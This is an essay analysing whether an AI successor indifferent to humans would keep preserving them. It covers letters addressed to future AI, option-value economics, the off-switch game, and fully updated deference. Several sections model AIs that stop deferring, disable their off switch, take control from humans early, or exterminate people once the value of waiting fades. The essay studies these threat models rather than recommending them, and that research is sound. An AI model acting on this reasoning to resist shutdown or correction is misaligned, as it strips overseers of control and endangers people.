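# Could an AI Successor's Instrumental Reasons to Preserve Humanity Expire?

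## What it means for a reason to preserve humanity to expire

In debates about the long-term future of artificial intelligence, a successor is an AI system, or a civilisation of them, that is more capable than humanity and able to decide whether humanity survives. Many people who write about successors ask how to make them care about humans. A few assume that nobody succeeded, and ask whether a successor indifferent to humans might still keep them alive because living humans help it get something else it wants.

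The question depends on the distinction between instrumental and final reasons. A farmer who keeps a dog to herd sheep has an instrumental reason to feed it. The farmer's daughter, who loves the dog for its own sake, has a final reason. When the family sells the sheep, the farmer's reason expires, but the daughter's is as strong as before. Similarly, a successor that valued human lives for their own sake would have a final reason to spare people. If it spared them because they kept its power stations running, their fate would depend on how long it needed them for electricity.

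An instrumental reason expires when it no longer outweighs the disadvantages of preserving humanity. If humans survive only until the last such reason expires, their reprieve was temporary. Lasting protection would require a reason or an arrangement that still holds no matter how much the successor learns or how powerful it becomes.

### Two letters to a future AI

Two of the main collections of instrumental reasons are open letters to the AI. Alexey Turchin (2017) posted the earlier one, *Message to Any Future AI*, as an entry for an AI alignment prize and later revised it under the same title (2021). He expects any AI with an interest in improving itself to read whatever humans have written about AI, so he only needs to put the text on the internet. He addresses it mainly to a "Young AI", a system that has begun to improve itself and already exceeds human intelligence but is not yet superintelligent.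 He has in mind an unfriendly AI, such as the "paperclip maximiser", the stock example of an AI that would turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. He writes that a benevolent AI should ignore the letter. He regards the letter as a last line of defence if alignment and containment have already failed, and he puts the chance that it makes an unsafe AI safer at around 1 per cent.

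The other letter is *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller 2023), by the economist James Miller, the mathematician Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy, who works in engineering, and Alexander Miller, who was then finishing a computer science degree. They borrow freely from Turchin and credit him throughout. They address a superintelligence that regards people mainly as atoms it could use for something else, and that will probably come across the letter before it has the power to destroy anyone. They also write for human readers, hoping some will sharpen the arguments.

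Turchin counts around 40 arguments in his letter, many of them variants of one another. These are the main reasons in the two texts:

- Killing everyone is irreversible, and the AI may later discover a use for humans that it cannot foresee now.
- The AI may have misunderstood its own goals, and its makers may be the ones who can correct it.
- Someone may have hidden code in the AI that will harm it if it turns on humans.
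- The AI may be inside a simulation whose owners want to see how it treats people.
- Humans hold unique information, produce data and can do useful work, especially while the AI is young.
- Other AIs may be wary of trading with one that killed its makers and took their property.
- Aliens, or a hidden AI loyal to humans, may be watching and may retaliate.
- AIs that the successor builds may follow its example, so it has an interest in a custom of sparing one's creators.
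- Humans in other branches of a quantum multiverse may favour the goals of an AI that spares humans here, even if the two sides can only reason about each other and never communicate.
- There may be a universal morality, still undiscovered, that forbids extermination.
- The universe may in some way need conscious observers, and the AI may not be one. (This one is Turchin's alone.)
- Keeping humans alive would take a tiny share of what a successor could command.

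Two of these are not instrumental reasons. Even if preserving humanity would require little of the AI, that is not itself a reason to do it, though it means a weak reason could be enough. And an AI that discovered a universal morality and came to care about it would value humans for their own sake, which is a final reason to preserve them. Most of the others depend on the word "may", which will cause problems.

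A reader of the 2017 version objected that arguments from someone with so much at stake are weak evidence. Turchin answered that a deal is different, because the human's wish to live is evidence that the human will keep it. He added that he would be content if an AI arrived at the arguments without reading him. The soundness of the reasons in a letter is therefore separate from the letter's power to persuade, which Turchin himself estimates is slight. A successor that never saw either letter would still have any of these reasons that are sound, for as long as they remained sound.

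### An answer from an indifferent AI

One commenter under the 2023 letter considered how long such a reason might last by playing an AI that wants only to produce as many squiggles as possible. The AI accepts part of the case for keeping humans, since they might help with squiggles in some way it has not yet thought of and take fairly few resources to keep. It will therefore probably keep them in some form until it knows that they do not help. But working out the best strategy is its top priority, and in time it will become capable of thinking of everything and will settle on a plan. The commenter concludes that the AI's present uncertainty should not give humans much comfort unless keeping them really is better for squiggles in the long run, for some more concrete reason.

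Any instrumental case for human survival has to meet this challenge. The commenter accepts that a successor may have reasons to spare humanity at first, but denies that those reasons last. The weak point is the phrase about thinking of everything. A powerful AI can find out whether a machine can do a human's job, but it may not be able to find out whether somebody outside its world is watching it. A doubt that no inquiry can settle would not expire when the commenter expects. The exception at the end also matters, because a concrete and durable benefit from humans would still be a reason to preserve them after every doubt was gone. So the commenter has not shown that all the reasons expire, but has shown that "you might be wrong about us" works only for a limited time on questions the successor can settle.

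The people who wrote the letters partly agree. Turchin warns that kindness an AI shows for practical reasons "will turn off as soon as the peer control disappears", meaning once nobody who could punish it is looking. He thinks sincere benevolence towards all beings would be far more reliable. Such benevolence would be a final reason to preserve humanity, not an instrumental one. When Miller and the co-authors turn to bargaining, they ask for a few more centuries in which humans could look for ways to be of value. In an update of their letter, Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) is more candid and seeks only "a deferral (perhaps for hundreds of human years)". Several hundred years would be worth a great deal to the people who lived in them, and humans might use the time to improve their position, but the reprieve would still be temporary.

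### Four ways a reason can end

The commenter was thinking of reasons that expire when uncertainty ends. Reasons that don't depend on uncertainty could also expire, in at least three other ways.

A reason that rests on uncertainty can expire when the AI learns more. For example, an AI may preserve humanity because its code might contain a hidden trap. A young AI cannot easily rule this out, and Turchin points out that searching for the trigger might set it off. An AI that had rebuilt itself from nothing, on hardware of its own design, would have much less to worry about, and once it was sure there was no trap, the reason would be gone. Learning could also strengthen the case for preserving humanity, but this is unlikely when the reason rests on something improbable. Suppose the successor has a well-calibrated credence of 1 per cent that humans have some hidden use. A thorough investigation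 will then find no such use in 99 cases out of 100. In the remaining case, the successor confirms the use and has a stronger reason to preserve humanity, though that reason could also expire.

Instrumental reasons to preserve humanity expire when the successor finds a substitute for humans. The essay *But why would the AI kill us?* answers the objection that humans have not killed all the cows by noting that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. Horses had not become any worse at pulling carts. The essay adds that one big reason people have not taken cows apart is that nobody yet has the skill to reassemble the parts into something more useful. On that view, an animal's safety depends partly on the limits of its keeper's engineering skill, and an AI successor is by definition better at engineering than humans are.

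The same point applies to less menial uses. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, disputes the hope that an AI devoted to truth would keep humans for their curiosity and conversation. It argues that humans would not come close to being the best option on any concrete measure of truth-seeking, and that even an AI that happened to like the kinds of truths people tend to express could get more of them another way. The argument is strongest where the successor wants a product and doesn't care where it came from. It is weaker if the successor needs actual humans, as it might if it wanted to know what they would do next.

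A reason to preserve humanity can also expire because another agent changes or disappears. Suppose a successor knows for certain that a rival AI exists and would refuse to deal with any successor that killed its makers. Suppose also that a replica of humanity would not fool the rival. The humans are safe while this remains true, but the rival may lose a war, merge with the successor, or stop caring about what happened on Earth. The humans would then lose their protection because it depended on the rival, even though they had not changed and could not have made themselves more useful.

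Finally, preserving humanity may become more dangerous or take up more resources, and a reason that was only just strong enough before would then no longer be enough. *But why would the AI kill us?* raises the worry that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first even if unaided humans could not. A successor that had tolerated people for their usefulness might stop if they started such a project. It might also want the space and material that humans depend on. Turchin concedes that an AI in a rush to build a large Dyson sphere, a structure around the sun to capture its energy, would probably consume the Earth. These drawbacks can also shrink, and he expects a successor that has spread through the galaxy to have less to gain from killing humans than a young one has.

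### Why the choice has to come out right every time

Turchin stresses that an AI that spares humanity today can still kill everyone later, whereas an AI that kills everyone gives up the choice. He means this as an argument for holding off, and it is a good one for an AI that is still learning. But the same asymmetry makes humanity's position precarious, because humanity survives only if the successor decides to preserve it every time the question comes up. In a civilisation of many AIs, a single member with the means to cause extinction might be enough to end humanity.

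If, for illustration, the last remaining reason has a 1 per cent chance of expiring each century, and humans die out when it does, they have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries (0.99^100) and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving five hundred. A lower but constant risk would only give them a longer reprieve. Lasting protection roughly means that the risk itself dies away, and it must do so fast enough. If the 1 per cent risk halved every century, for example, the total chance of extinction over all future time would stay under 2 per cent.

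A reason to preserve humanity holds at a given moment if the expected benefit of keeping humans alive for a further period exceeds the loss. The benefit is whatever serves the successor's own goals, including the value of still being able to choose later. The loss is everything the successor gives up or risks by sparing people, minus the effort it saves by not killing them. That effort is not always trivial. Turchin imagines an AI that has no further use for its human workers but does not consider their atoms worth the effort of extermination, so they linger as "a form of garbage".

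Turchin writes the test out as a sum. Rearranged a little, it reads:

value of preserving humans = value of satisfying any simulators + value of other uses of humans + value of honouring deals with distant or future agents − value of permanently removing the risk from humans − value of their atoms and habitat

Turchin says humans survive only if the total stays above zero at every time t. The terms show the four ways these reasons can end. The value of satisfying simulators drops to nothing if the AI becomes sure there are none; the value of human work disappears when machines do it better; deals lapse when the other party is gone; and the two subtracted terms grow when humans become more dangerous or their planet more desirable. Turchin believes the total will always be positive because he expects human atoms to become less valuable to an AI as it grows. But he also describes humans as becoming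 less useful, and the total could turn negative if their usefulness falls faster than the value of their atoms. Settling the question would take an argument about which falls faster.

The word "living" in the test also matters, because a few of the reasons might be satisfied by a good enough recording of people. Such a reason expires, as a reason to keep anyone alive, once the recording is finished. If extermination is unavoidable, Turchin asks the AI to do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them, so that it could bring them back if it found a use for them. That is better than nothing from a human point of view. Many of the reasons would be satisfied by a small colony, and Turchin's own conclusion from the sum is only that an AI would want to keep "some humans" alive.

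## Why waiting to learn more protects humanity only for a time

The most general reason to spare humanity applies even if a successor has no particular use for humans. A successor that expects to know more later should put off choices it cannot reverse, such as wiping out humanity. Solow and Polasky (1999) describe similar reasoning about wild species that nobody uses today. One of them may turn out to contain a medicine, so it has option value, the value of keeping an irreversible choice open until more is known.

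Both letters to a future AI use this argument. Turchin adds that an AI's opinion of humans will probably change as it improves itself, and that letting even one person die loses information. The letter by Miller and co-authors tells an AI that plans to turn planets into computers that it should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and should value keeping its options open accordingly. Neither letter works out how much waiting is worth. Statisticians and economists developed tools for calculating this decades ago, and those tools give a less encouraging answer than the letters do.

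### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces its forerunners, including an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

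The idea of the proof is simple. An agent that chooses now must settle on one act, whatever the evidence would have shown. An agent that looks first can choose a different act for each result. It could also choose the same act every time, so it cannot expect to do worse. In symbols, with E for a possible result, p(E) for its probability and EU for expected utility:

Σ p(E) × max EU(act given E) ≥ max EU(act)

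The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Otherwise the left side is larger, and the difference is the value of information.

The successor in the earlier example has a credence of 1 per cent that humans have a hidden use. If that use would be worth 50 units to it and keeping humans would use up 1 unit, keeping them has an expected value of −0.5 (0.01 × 50 − 1) on present evidence, so the successor would rather kill them and get zero. But if it can find out whether the use exists without losing anything, it will keep humans in the one case in a hundred where the use exists, for a gain of 49, and kill them in the other ninety-nine. Looking first is worth 0.49 to it, so it should spare everyone until it has looked. If the use were worth only 0.9 units, no discovery could change its choice, and looking would be worth nothing.

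An AI successor that would kill humans if it had to decide on present evidence can still have a good reason to wait to learn more, though it will probably kill them eventually.

Good's assumptions are also demanding. Neth (2025) uses this point in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* to dispute the claim that an AI unsure of human preferences would always let people switch it off. The agent must be certain that it will maximise expected utility and update its credences by conditionalisation, the standard rule. Neth doubts that a sufficiently advanced AI would be certain of this, since exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. If there is any chance that the agent will break the rule, then in some situation it is rational for it to refuse free evidence. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse, because evidence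 can mislead.

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, describes an agent, Rita, who is unsure only about which theory of rational choice is correct. She can bet on a fair coin for 96 or nothing, or she can pass and keep 32. An oracle offers to tell her whether ordinary expected utility theory or a certain risk-averse theory is right. Under the ordinary theory, betting scores 48, asking the oracle 40 and passing 32. Under the risk-averse theory, the scores are 24, 22 and 32. Asking therefore scores lower than betting straight away under both theories. Russell thinks this may suggest that Rita needs a better theory than either. Still, a successor with doubts like Rita's could not rely on Good's theorem as a reason to wait.

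The assumption that the evidence is free fails most obviously. Neth takes this to mean that learning changes neither the agent's options nor its goals. A successor that spares humans while it learns gives up the resources they use, and they may build a rival to it in the meantime.

### Irreversible choices

Good's theorem covers any choice, reversible or not. Economists have also studied choices where one option permanently rules out the others. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered the development of wild land, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

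Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. In the first, a planner either preserves a tract of land or develops it. At the start of the second, the planner learns what each course is worth. Land that is still wild can then go either way, but developed land stays developed. A planner who forgets about the coming news works out the average benefit of each course and credits preservation with the larger average. A planner who remembers it credits preservation with the average of whichever benefit turns out larger. The difference is the option value:

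option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E is the expected value, and both terms are second-period benefits. The difference cannot be negative, for the same reason that Good's agent cannot expect to lose by looking. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not mind risk. The argument of the two letters is the same, with extermination in place of development.

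Option value may still be too small to change the decision. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which must then be "balanced against costs in the usual way". Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend Arrow and Fisher against a critic who had confused option value with the net advantage of waiting, which, unlike option value, can be negative. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the general rule that an irreversible investment should go ahead only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

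Ignorance can even be a reason to act. Fisher and Hanemann point out that if drilling is the only way to find out how much oil lies under the seabed, uncertainty is a reason to drill a few exploratory wells. An indifferent successor might similarly kill a few people to find out whether some hidden guardian would react. Option value would give it a reason not to wipe out humanity, but no reason to leave everyone unharmed.

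### How fast the value of waiting falls

A simple model shows how much protection waiting to learn more gives humanity. Let X be the net value to the successor of keeping humans rather than killing them. The successor does not know X, but its best estimate is −1, so on present evidence it would kill them. Further study would change this estimate, and the successor expects the revised estimate to follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ. σ measures how much the successor can still learn about X, which may be much less than how much it does not know.

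If the revised estimate is above zero, the successor keeps humans and expects to gain that amount. If it is below zero, the successor kills them and gets zero. On average, then, learning before acting is worth

σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it.

| σ | Value of learning before acting | Chance that the successor then keeps humans |
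|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.0042 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.003% |

The value falls by a larger factor each time σ halves. Halving σ from 2 to 1 divides the value by about five, while halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 divides it by more than two thousand. At σ = 0.25, the new evidence would have to be four standard deviations better than expected to change the successor's mind.

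Now suppose that keeping humans alive until the study is finished has a running cost of 0.01, a hundredth of what the successor expects to lose by keeping them for good. Waiting is worthwhile only while σ is above about 0.58. If the running cost were a millionth of that expected loss, the threshold would be about 0.24. If σ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the successor makes n observations, a running cost ten thousand times lower justifies fewer than six times as many observations. The running cost therefore affects this reason for preserving humanity less than one might expect, though the real cost may not be that low.

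Turchin suggests that the successor may prefer to postpone these questions until it is the size of a galaxy, and spare people in the meantime, because answering them earlier might take more computation than it would gain by using human atoms for its computers. That would keep σ high for a while. But as the successor grows, the computation takes a smaller share of its resources, and it may answer many of the questions in the course of other work.

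### Growing stakes and new questions

A defender of the letters might reply that the stakes grow too. A successor that spreads through space has more to gain from a discovery than one confined to Earth, so the value of waiting might rise even as there is less left to learn. If the successor expands at a steady speed in all directions, the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. Suppose it also makes observations at a steady rate, so that all the gains and losses in the model grow in proportion to n³ while σ² shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If σ is 2 when n is 1, the value of learning changes as follows:

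| Observations (n) | σ | Value of learning, with stakes growing as n³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 0.125 | less than a billionth |

The reply is right for a while. If the running cost stayed at 0.01, the successor would wait for about 100 observations instead of about 12. But the value of learning eventually falls roughly exponentially, which is too fast for any cubic change to offset.

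Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved something similar for a broad class of problems. Their agent chooses among finitely many acts without knowing which of finitely many states the world is in, and can buy independent observations at a fixed price. The value of what is left to learn after n observations shrinks like ρⁿ/√n, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and is lower for more informative observations. When observations are cheap, the number worth buying therefore grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the stakes to the price. If ρ is a half, stakes a thousand times larger justify only about ten more observations.

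The cubic example assumes that the expected loss from keeping humans grows along with everything else, but the expected value of a hidden use can fall even if human needs stay the same and the use becomes more valuable. Suppose each search would have an even chance of finding the use if it existed. Thirty failed searches would then reduce the odds that it exists by a factor of about a billion. If the use had become 27,000 (30³) times more valuable in the meantime, its expected value would still be only about a forty-thousandth of what it was at the start.

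The result would be different if the successor stayed close to indifferent. If its estimate of X were zero rather than −1, learning would be worth about 0.4σ, which falls only in proportion to 1/√n, so stakes that grew as n³ would easily outpace it. Moscarini and Smith cite a related 1986 result by the statistician Mammen. If the agent's starting credences and payoffs are chosen anew at each stage to make the next observation as useful as possible, the value of that observation falls only about as fast as 1/n. A successor would be very unlikely to stay this close to indifferent on a single question.

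It would not need such luck if new questions kept coming up. A new branch of physics or a new kind of project might suggest uses for humans that nobody had considered, and σ would rise again. Turchin seems to expect something like this. He would have the AI put off every irreversible act until it has either finished improving itself or explored and fully modeled the whole universe, whichever comes first. That could take billions of years, but the wait would still end. A successor that compared costs with benefits would probably stop waiting much sooner, because σ depends on what it can still learn about the value of humans. It might have a galaxy left to explore but no longer expect anything there to change its estimate of that value.

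### If the successor could bring humans back

Option value depends on irreversibility as well as uncertainty. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) observe in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that there is no irreversibility if the first choice does not restrict the second. According to *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, uncertainty does not affect when a firm should invest if the firm can undo the investment. A successor that could recreate humans with few resources, and well enough for its purposes, could kill them today and change its mind later.

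Suppose the successor would have to give up R in value to recreate humans. Sparing them now saves it at most R, and only if it would later have wanted them back, so the option value cannot exceed R multiplied by the chance of that. At σ = 1, the chance is 16 per cent. If the successor cannot recreate humans, the option value is 0.083, as before. It drops to about 0.015 if R is 0.1, and below 0.002 if R is 0.01. As recreating humans gets easier, this reason to preserve them can therefore expire while the successor is still just as uncertain about X.

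In their letter, Miller and co-authors ask the AI whether it is sure that keeping humans would take more resources than eliminating and later resurrecting them. But an AI that killed everyone would spend resources on resurrection only if it turned out to want humans again, so the comparison favours killing more than the question suggests. They also ask an AI that is determined to kill people to first make sure it can bring them back. This request is sensible if they fear they may not persuade the AI to spare people, but an AI that complied would remove most of the option value of sparing them, because it could bring them back later.

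Turchin similarly proposes that an AI that needs the Earth's material to get started in space could upload human minds, use the planet, and recreate it when resources are easier to obtain. He estimates that information about humans would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material, but warns that reconstructing a person without a record might be almost impossible. The successor would therefore have to keep people alive at least until it had finished recording them.

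Records may not fully replace living humans, because if humans have a use that nobody can foresee, as the argument for waiting suggests they may, a successor cannot be sure which details to record. It might save every genome and brain scan and later find that it needed something about how people behave together. A few purposes might also require the original population, if some other agent could tell it from a copy. These doubts preserve some of the option value of preserving humanity, but they shrink as the records improve, and a successor could test its methods by recreating a small group while the originals were still alive.

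### Doubts that waiting cannot settle

Fisher stresses that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting. If the successor can never answer a question, then σ is zero for that question, however uncertain the successor is, and it has no reason to wait for the answer.

The successor may still have a reason to keep humans as insurance, if they would help in some disaster that it could neither rule out nor foresee. A household buys a fire extinguisher for a similar reason, without expecting to learn beforehand whether there will be a fire. The successor's estimate of X already includes this insurance value, because the estimate averages over everything that might be true, including things the successor will never discover.

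For example, suppose the successor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that only living humans could avert, and no investigation could change that estimate. The disaster would destroy 3,000 units of what the successor values. Humans are of no other use to it, and keeping them alive would use up 1 unit. They are worth 3 units as insurance, so the successor should keep them, and nothing it learns will end this reason. If the disaster would destroy only 500 units, humans would be worth half a unit as insurance, and the successor should kill them at once because it would gain nothing by waiting.

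None of this requires the successor to dislike risk, since in the example it only compares averages. Fisher mentions an older concept of option value that does involve risk aversion and can be positive or negative. A successor that gave large losses disproportionate weight would give up more to keep the same option open.

A doubt that can never be settled may also be a reason against preserving humans, because their survival might cause the disaster instead of preventing it. If the successor thought both possibilities equally likely and the harm at stake equally large, they would cancel out. Turchin's point that an AI can always kill everyone later is a good reason to wait when the AI may learn something in the meantime. When it never will, keeping that option open has no value to it, and the case for preserving humans depends on showing that they are more likely to help than to harm.

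## A successor's doubts about its own goals and mistakes

The letters to a future AI ask it to doubt its own goals as well as its opinion of humans, since its makers may be able to correct it. It may also have a fault that it cannot detect, and living humans might be able to help if the fault ever did serious damage. A successor can have either doubt without the other, since an agent that is sure of its goals can still make mistakes in pursuing them.

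A doubt about its goal gives a successor a reason to consult humans only if that goal refers to them in some way. An AI that wants squiggles, and knows that it does, has no reason to ask its makers what they meant it to want, because it doesn't care whether they meant something else. But if an AI's goal is to finish a monument exactly as its company's founders imagined it, the AI has an instrumental reason to ask them what they had in mind, even though it doesn't care about the founders themselves.

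### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an AI that is unsure of its target would let a human overrule it. Their robot wants to do whatever is best for a human but doesn't know what that is. The human knows how much she would gain or lose from the robot's plan, though she cannot write out all her preferences in advance. The robot moves first and has three options:

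- It can carry out the plan at once, for whatever the plan is worth to the human.
- It can switch itself off, for a result of zero.
- It can tell the human the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human approves the plan if it would benefit her and switches the robot off if it would harm her, so by waiting, the robot gets the benefit of good plans without the harm of bad ones. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. This is Good's theorem again, with the human's decision as the free evidence.

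Neth explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she says no, Rob does nothing, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average (0.6 × 30).

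The advantage shrinks as Rob becomes more confident that Alice will like the hotel:

| Possible value to Alice | Chance she would dislike it | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking | Error rate above which Rob should not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

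The gain from asking is proportional to the square of the chance that Alice would dislike the hotel, so when that chance falls from 40 to 10 per cent, the gain falls by a factor of sixteen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. If the human is rational, this robot's gain from waiting follows the same formula as the value of learning in the earlier model of waiting, so it falls even faster as the robot's uncertainty shrinks.

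The last column of the table allows for Alice giving the wrong answer. Neth points out that she might lie, deceive herself, or say yes over a line so bad that Rob hears no. If the answer Rob hears has a probability ε of being the opposite of what she wants, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε in the second row, and Rob does better by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. In the first row, Rob should still ask even if the answer is wrong three times in ten. An AI that is nearly certain what a human wants therefore benefits from asking only if the human's answers are very reliable.

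Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, put the general point simply: whether the AI should defer depends on how confident it is of deciding correctly and how confident it is that the human would. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an exact version:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

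Here s is how steeply, on average, the human's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. As σ shrinks to zero, only the second term is left, and it can never make waiting the better choice. A robot that is certain what the human wants will wait only for a human who never makes a mistake. The paper's example is a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows that it should drive there safely, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A successor might see humanity much as the car sees the toddler.

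Deference can also fail while the AI is still in serious doubt. Neth gives two reasons. The answer may be misleading, or the AI may not value learning, if it is one of the exceptions to Good's theorem. He also distinguishes listening from deferring. In the second row, if Alice's answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, asking and then obeying her is worth about 39.7 to Rob. Asking and then deciding for itself is worth 40, but only because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

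None of these results applies to an AI that was never trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this objection to the off-switch game and proposes changing the AI's goal, whatever it is, so that the AI accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly gives an AI a chosen set of values so that it leaves its off switch alone. An AI built in either way would defer because of its goals rather than doubt, so it could keep deferring after the doubt ended. But its makers would have to succeed in giving it those goals, and if a successor is indifferent to humans, its makers probably failed at something similar.

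### How deference fades as the AI learns

The hotel table shows four assistants with different beliefs, but a single assistant could move down the table as it got to know Alice. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this process. In the model, a human gives a robot a series of orders and sometimes makes mistakes. The robot uses the orders to estimate what she wants, then does whatever is best according to its estimate. In the simulations, the robot follows most orders at first and fewer as it learns, until it follows only those that are the best she could have given.

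Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. If she gives the best order 70 per cent of the time, for example, an experienced robot will do as she says 70 per cent of the time, and it would have done the same things without her orders. The worse she is at giving orders, the more the robot eventually gains by ignoring the bad ones, although it also learns her preferences more slowly from erratic orders.

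The robot can stop obeying too soon, even by its own standards. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more if its model includes irrelevant features. If the monument AI had never considered that the founders might care about the monument's shadow, it would dismiss their complaints about the shadow as noise. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model could account for them. If the model does badly, the robot keeps obeying. This helps a robot that has left something out, but a robot that passes its own check is free to start disobeying.

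An AI doesn't have to learn everything before it can stop deferring. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a robot that learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. The robot can never fully recover the scale on which she ranks the recipes, because different scales lead to the same choices. But that uncertainty doesn't affect which risotto it should cook. The paper also shows that an AI in its model leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility, so uncertainty is necessary for deference but may not be enough.

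*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the AI knows things the human doesn't. In one example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The assistant knows whether the code is for the old or the new version of the operating system, and the user knows which version she has. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, at a loss of 5, while running old code on the new system loses only 1. The pair can average at most 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code, but they average 1.75 if it asks about new code and runs old code without asking. Even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants only what she wants, it does better by sometimes acting without asking her.

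Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that knows nothing useful beyond what a rational human knows can always defer to her without loss, while an AI that knows everything useful that she knows never needs to defer. A successor that studies humanity for long enough moves from the first position towards the second, although the path can be irregular. In some cases they found, giving the human more information makes the AI defer less often.

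### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this end point to argue against relying on an AI's uncertainty to keep it under control. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a reply from MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The post's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. The AI would have an excellent reason to ask people about colours, but only until it had the answer, and that reason wouldn't make it reconsider the paperclips.

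The objection is strongest when the AI has a lot to learn. Suppose an AI thinks that two goals are equally likely to be its true one, and that they conflict so sharply that no plan does well on both. If it knew the right goal, it could achieve 100 units of value. Its best compromise achieves 30, whichever goal is right. Humans know the right goal, and if they shut the AI down and acted on their own, they would achieve 40 units by that goal's standards. Shutting down is then better than pursuing the compromise, even though humans are much less capable than the AI.

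However, the AI can do better by avoiding shutdown, studying humans until it knows which goal is right, and then achieving nearly 100. Arbital considers blocking this option by making the AI believe that it cannot learn its true goal by observation. But the AI had a reason to defer only because it believed that humans would act on the right goal, and if their actions depend on that goal, the AI can learn about it by watching them.

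A doubt that no observation can settle does not protect humanity either. An AI that has learned all it can will weight its possible goals by their remaining probabilities and pursue the weighted average. If it is still unsure whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples, it might fill half the universe with each. Arbital points out that this would probably score better on the average of the two goals than anything humans would plausibly do. The AI would still be uncertain, but it would behave exactly like an AI with a fixed goal.

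An AI may foresee that it will want to run things without human interference once it has finished learning. If so, it has a reason to avoid being shut down now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her decision about the off switch. If it had other sources, they write, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide what to do.

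The AI in the example can foresee that it will stop deferring, but not which goal it will settle on, and it needs to study humans to find out. It therefore has a reason to take away their control early, which would not necessarily involve killing anyone, and to keep at least some of them alive.

Ivan Vendrov, who defends the use of uncertainty about human preferences, replied that fully updated deference is not much of a problem in itself. He attributes the trouble in Arbital's example to an AI that gives no credence to what humans really value. On his account, an AI that gives this some credence and learns well would refuse to shut down, after learning all it can, only if it believed that shutting down would be bad by humans' own standards. Humans lose nothing by the refusal if the AI is right, and if it is wrong, the problem is its mistaken beliefs, which could come from an error in its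 code and would threaten almost any approach to alignment.

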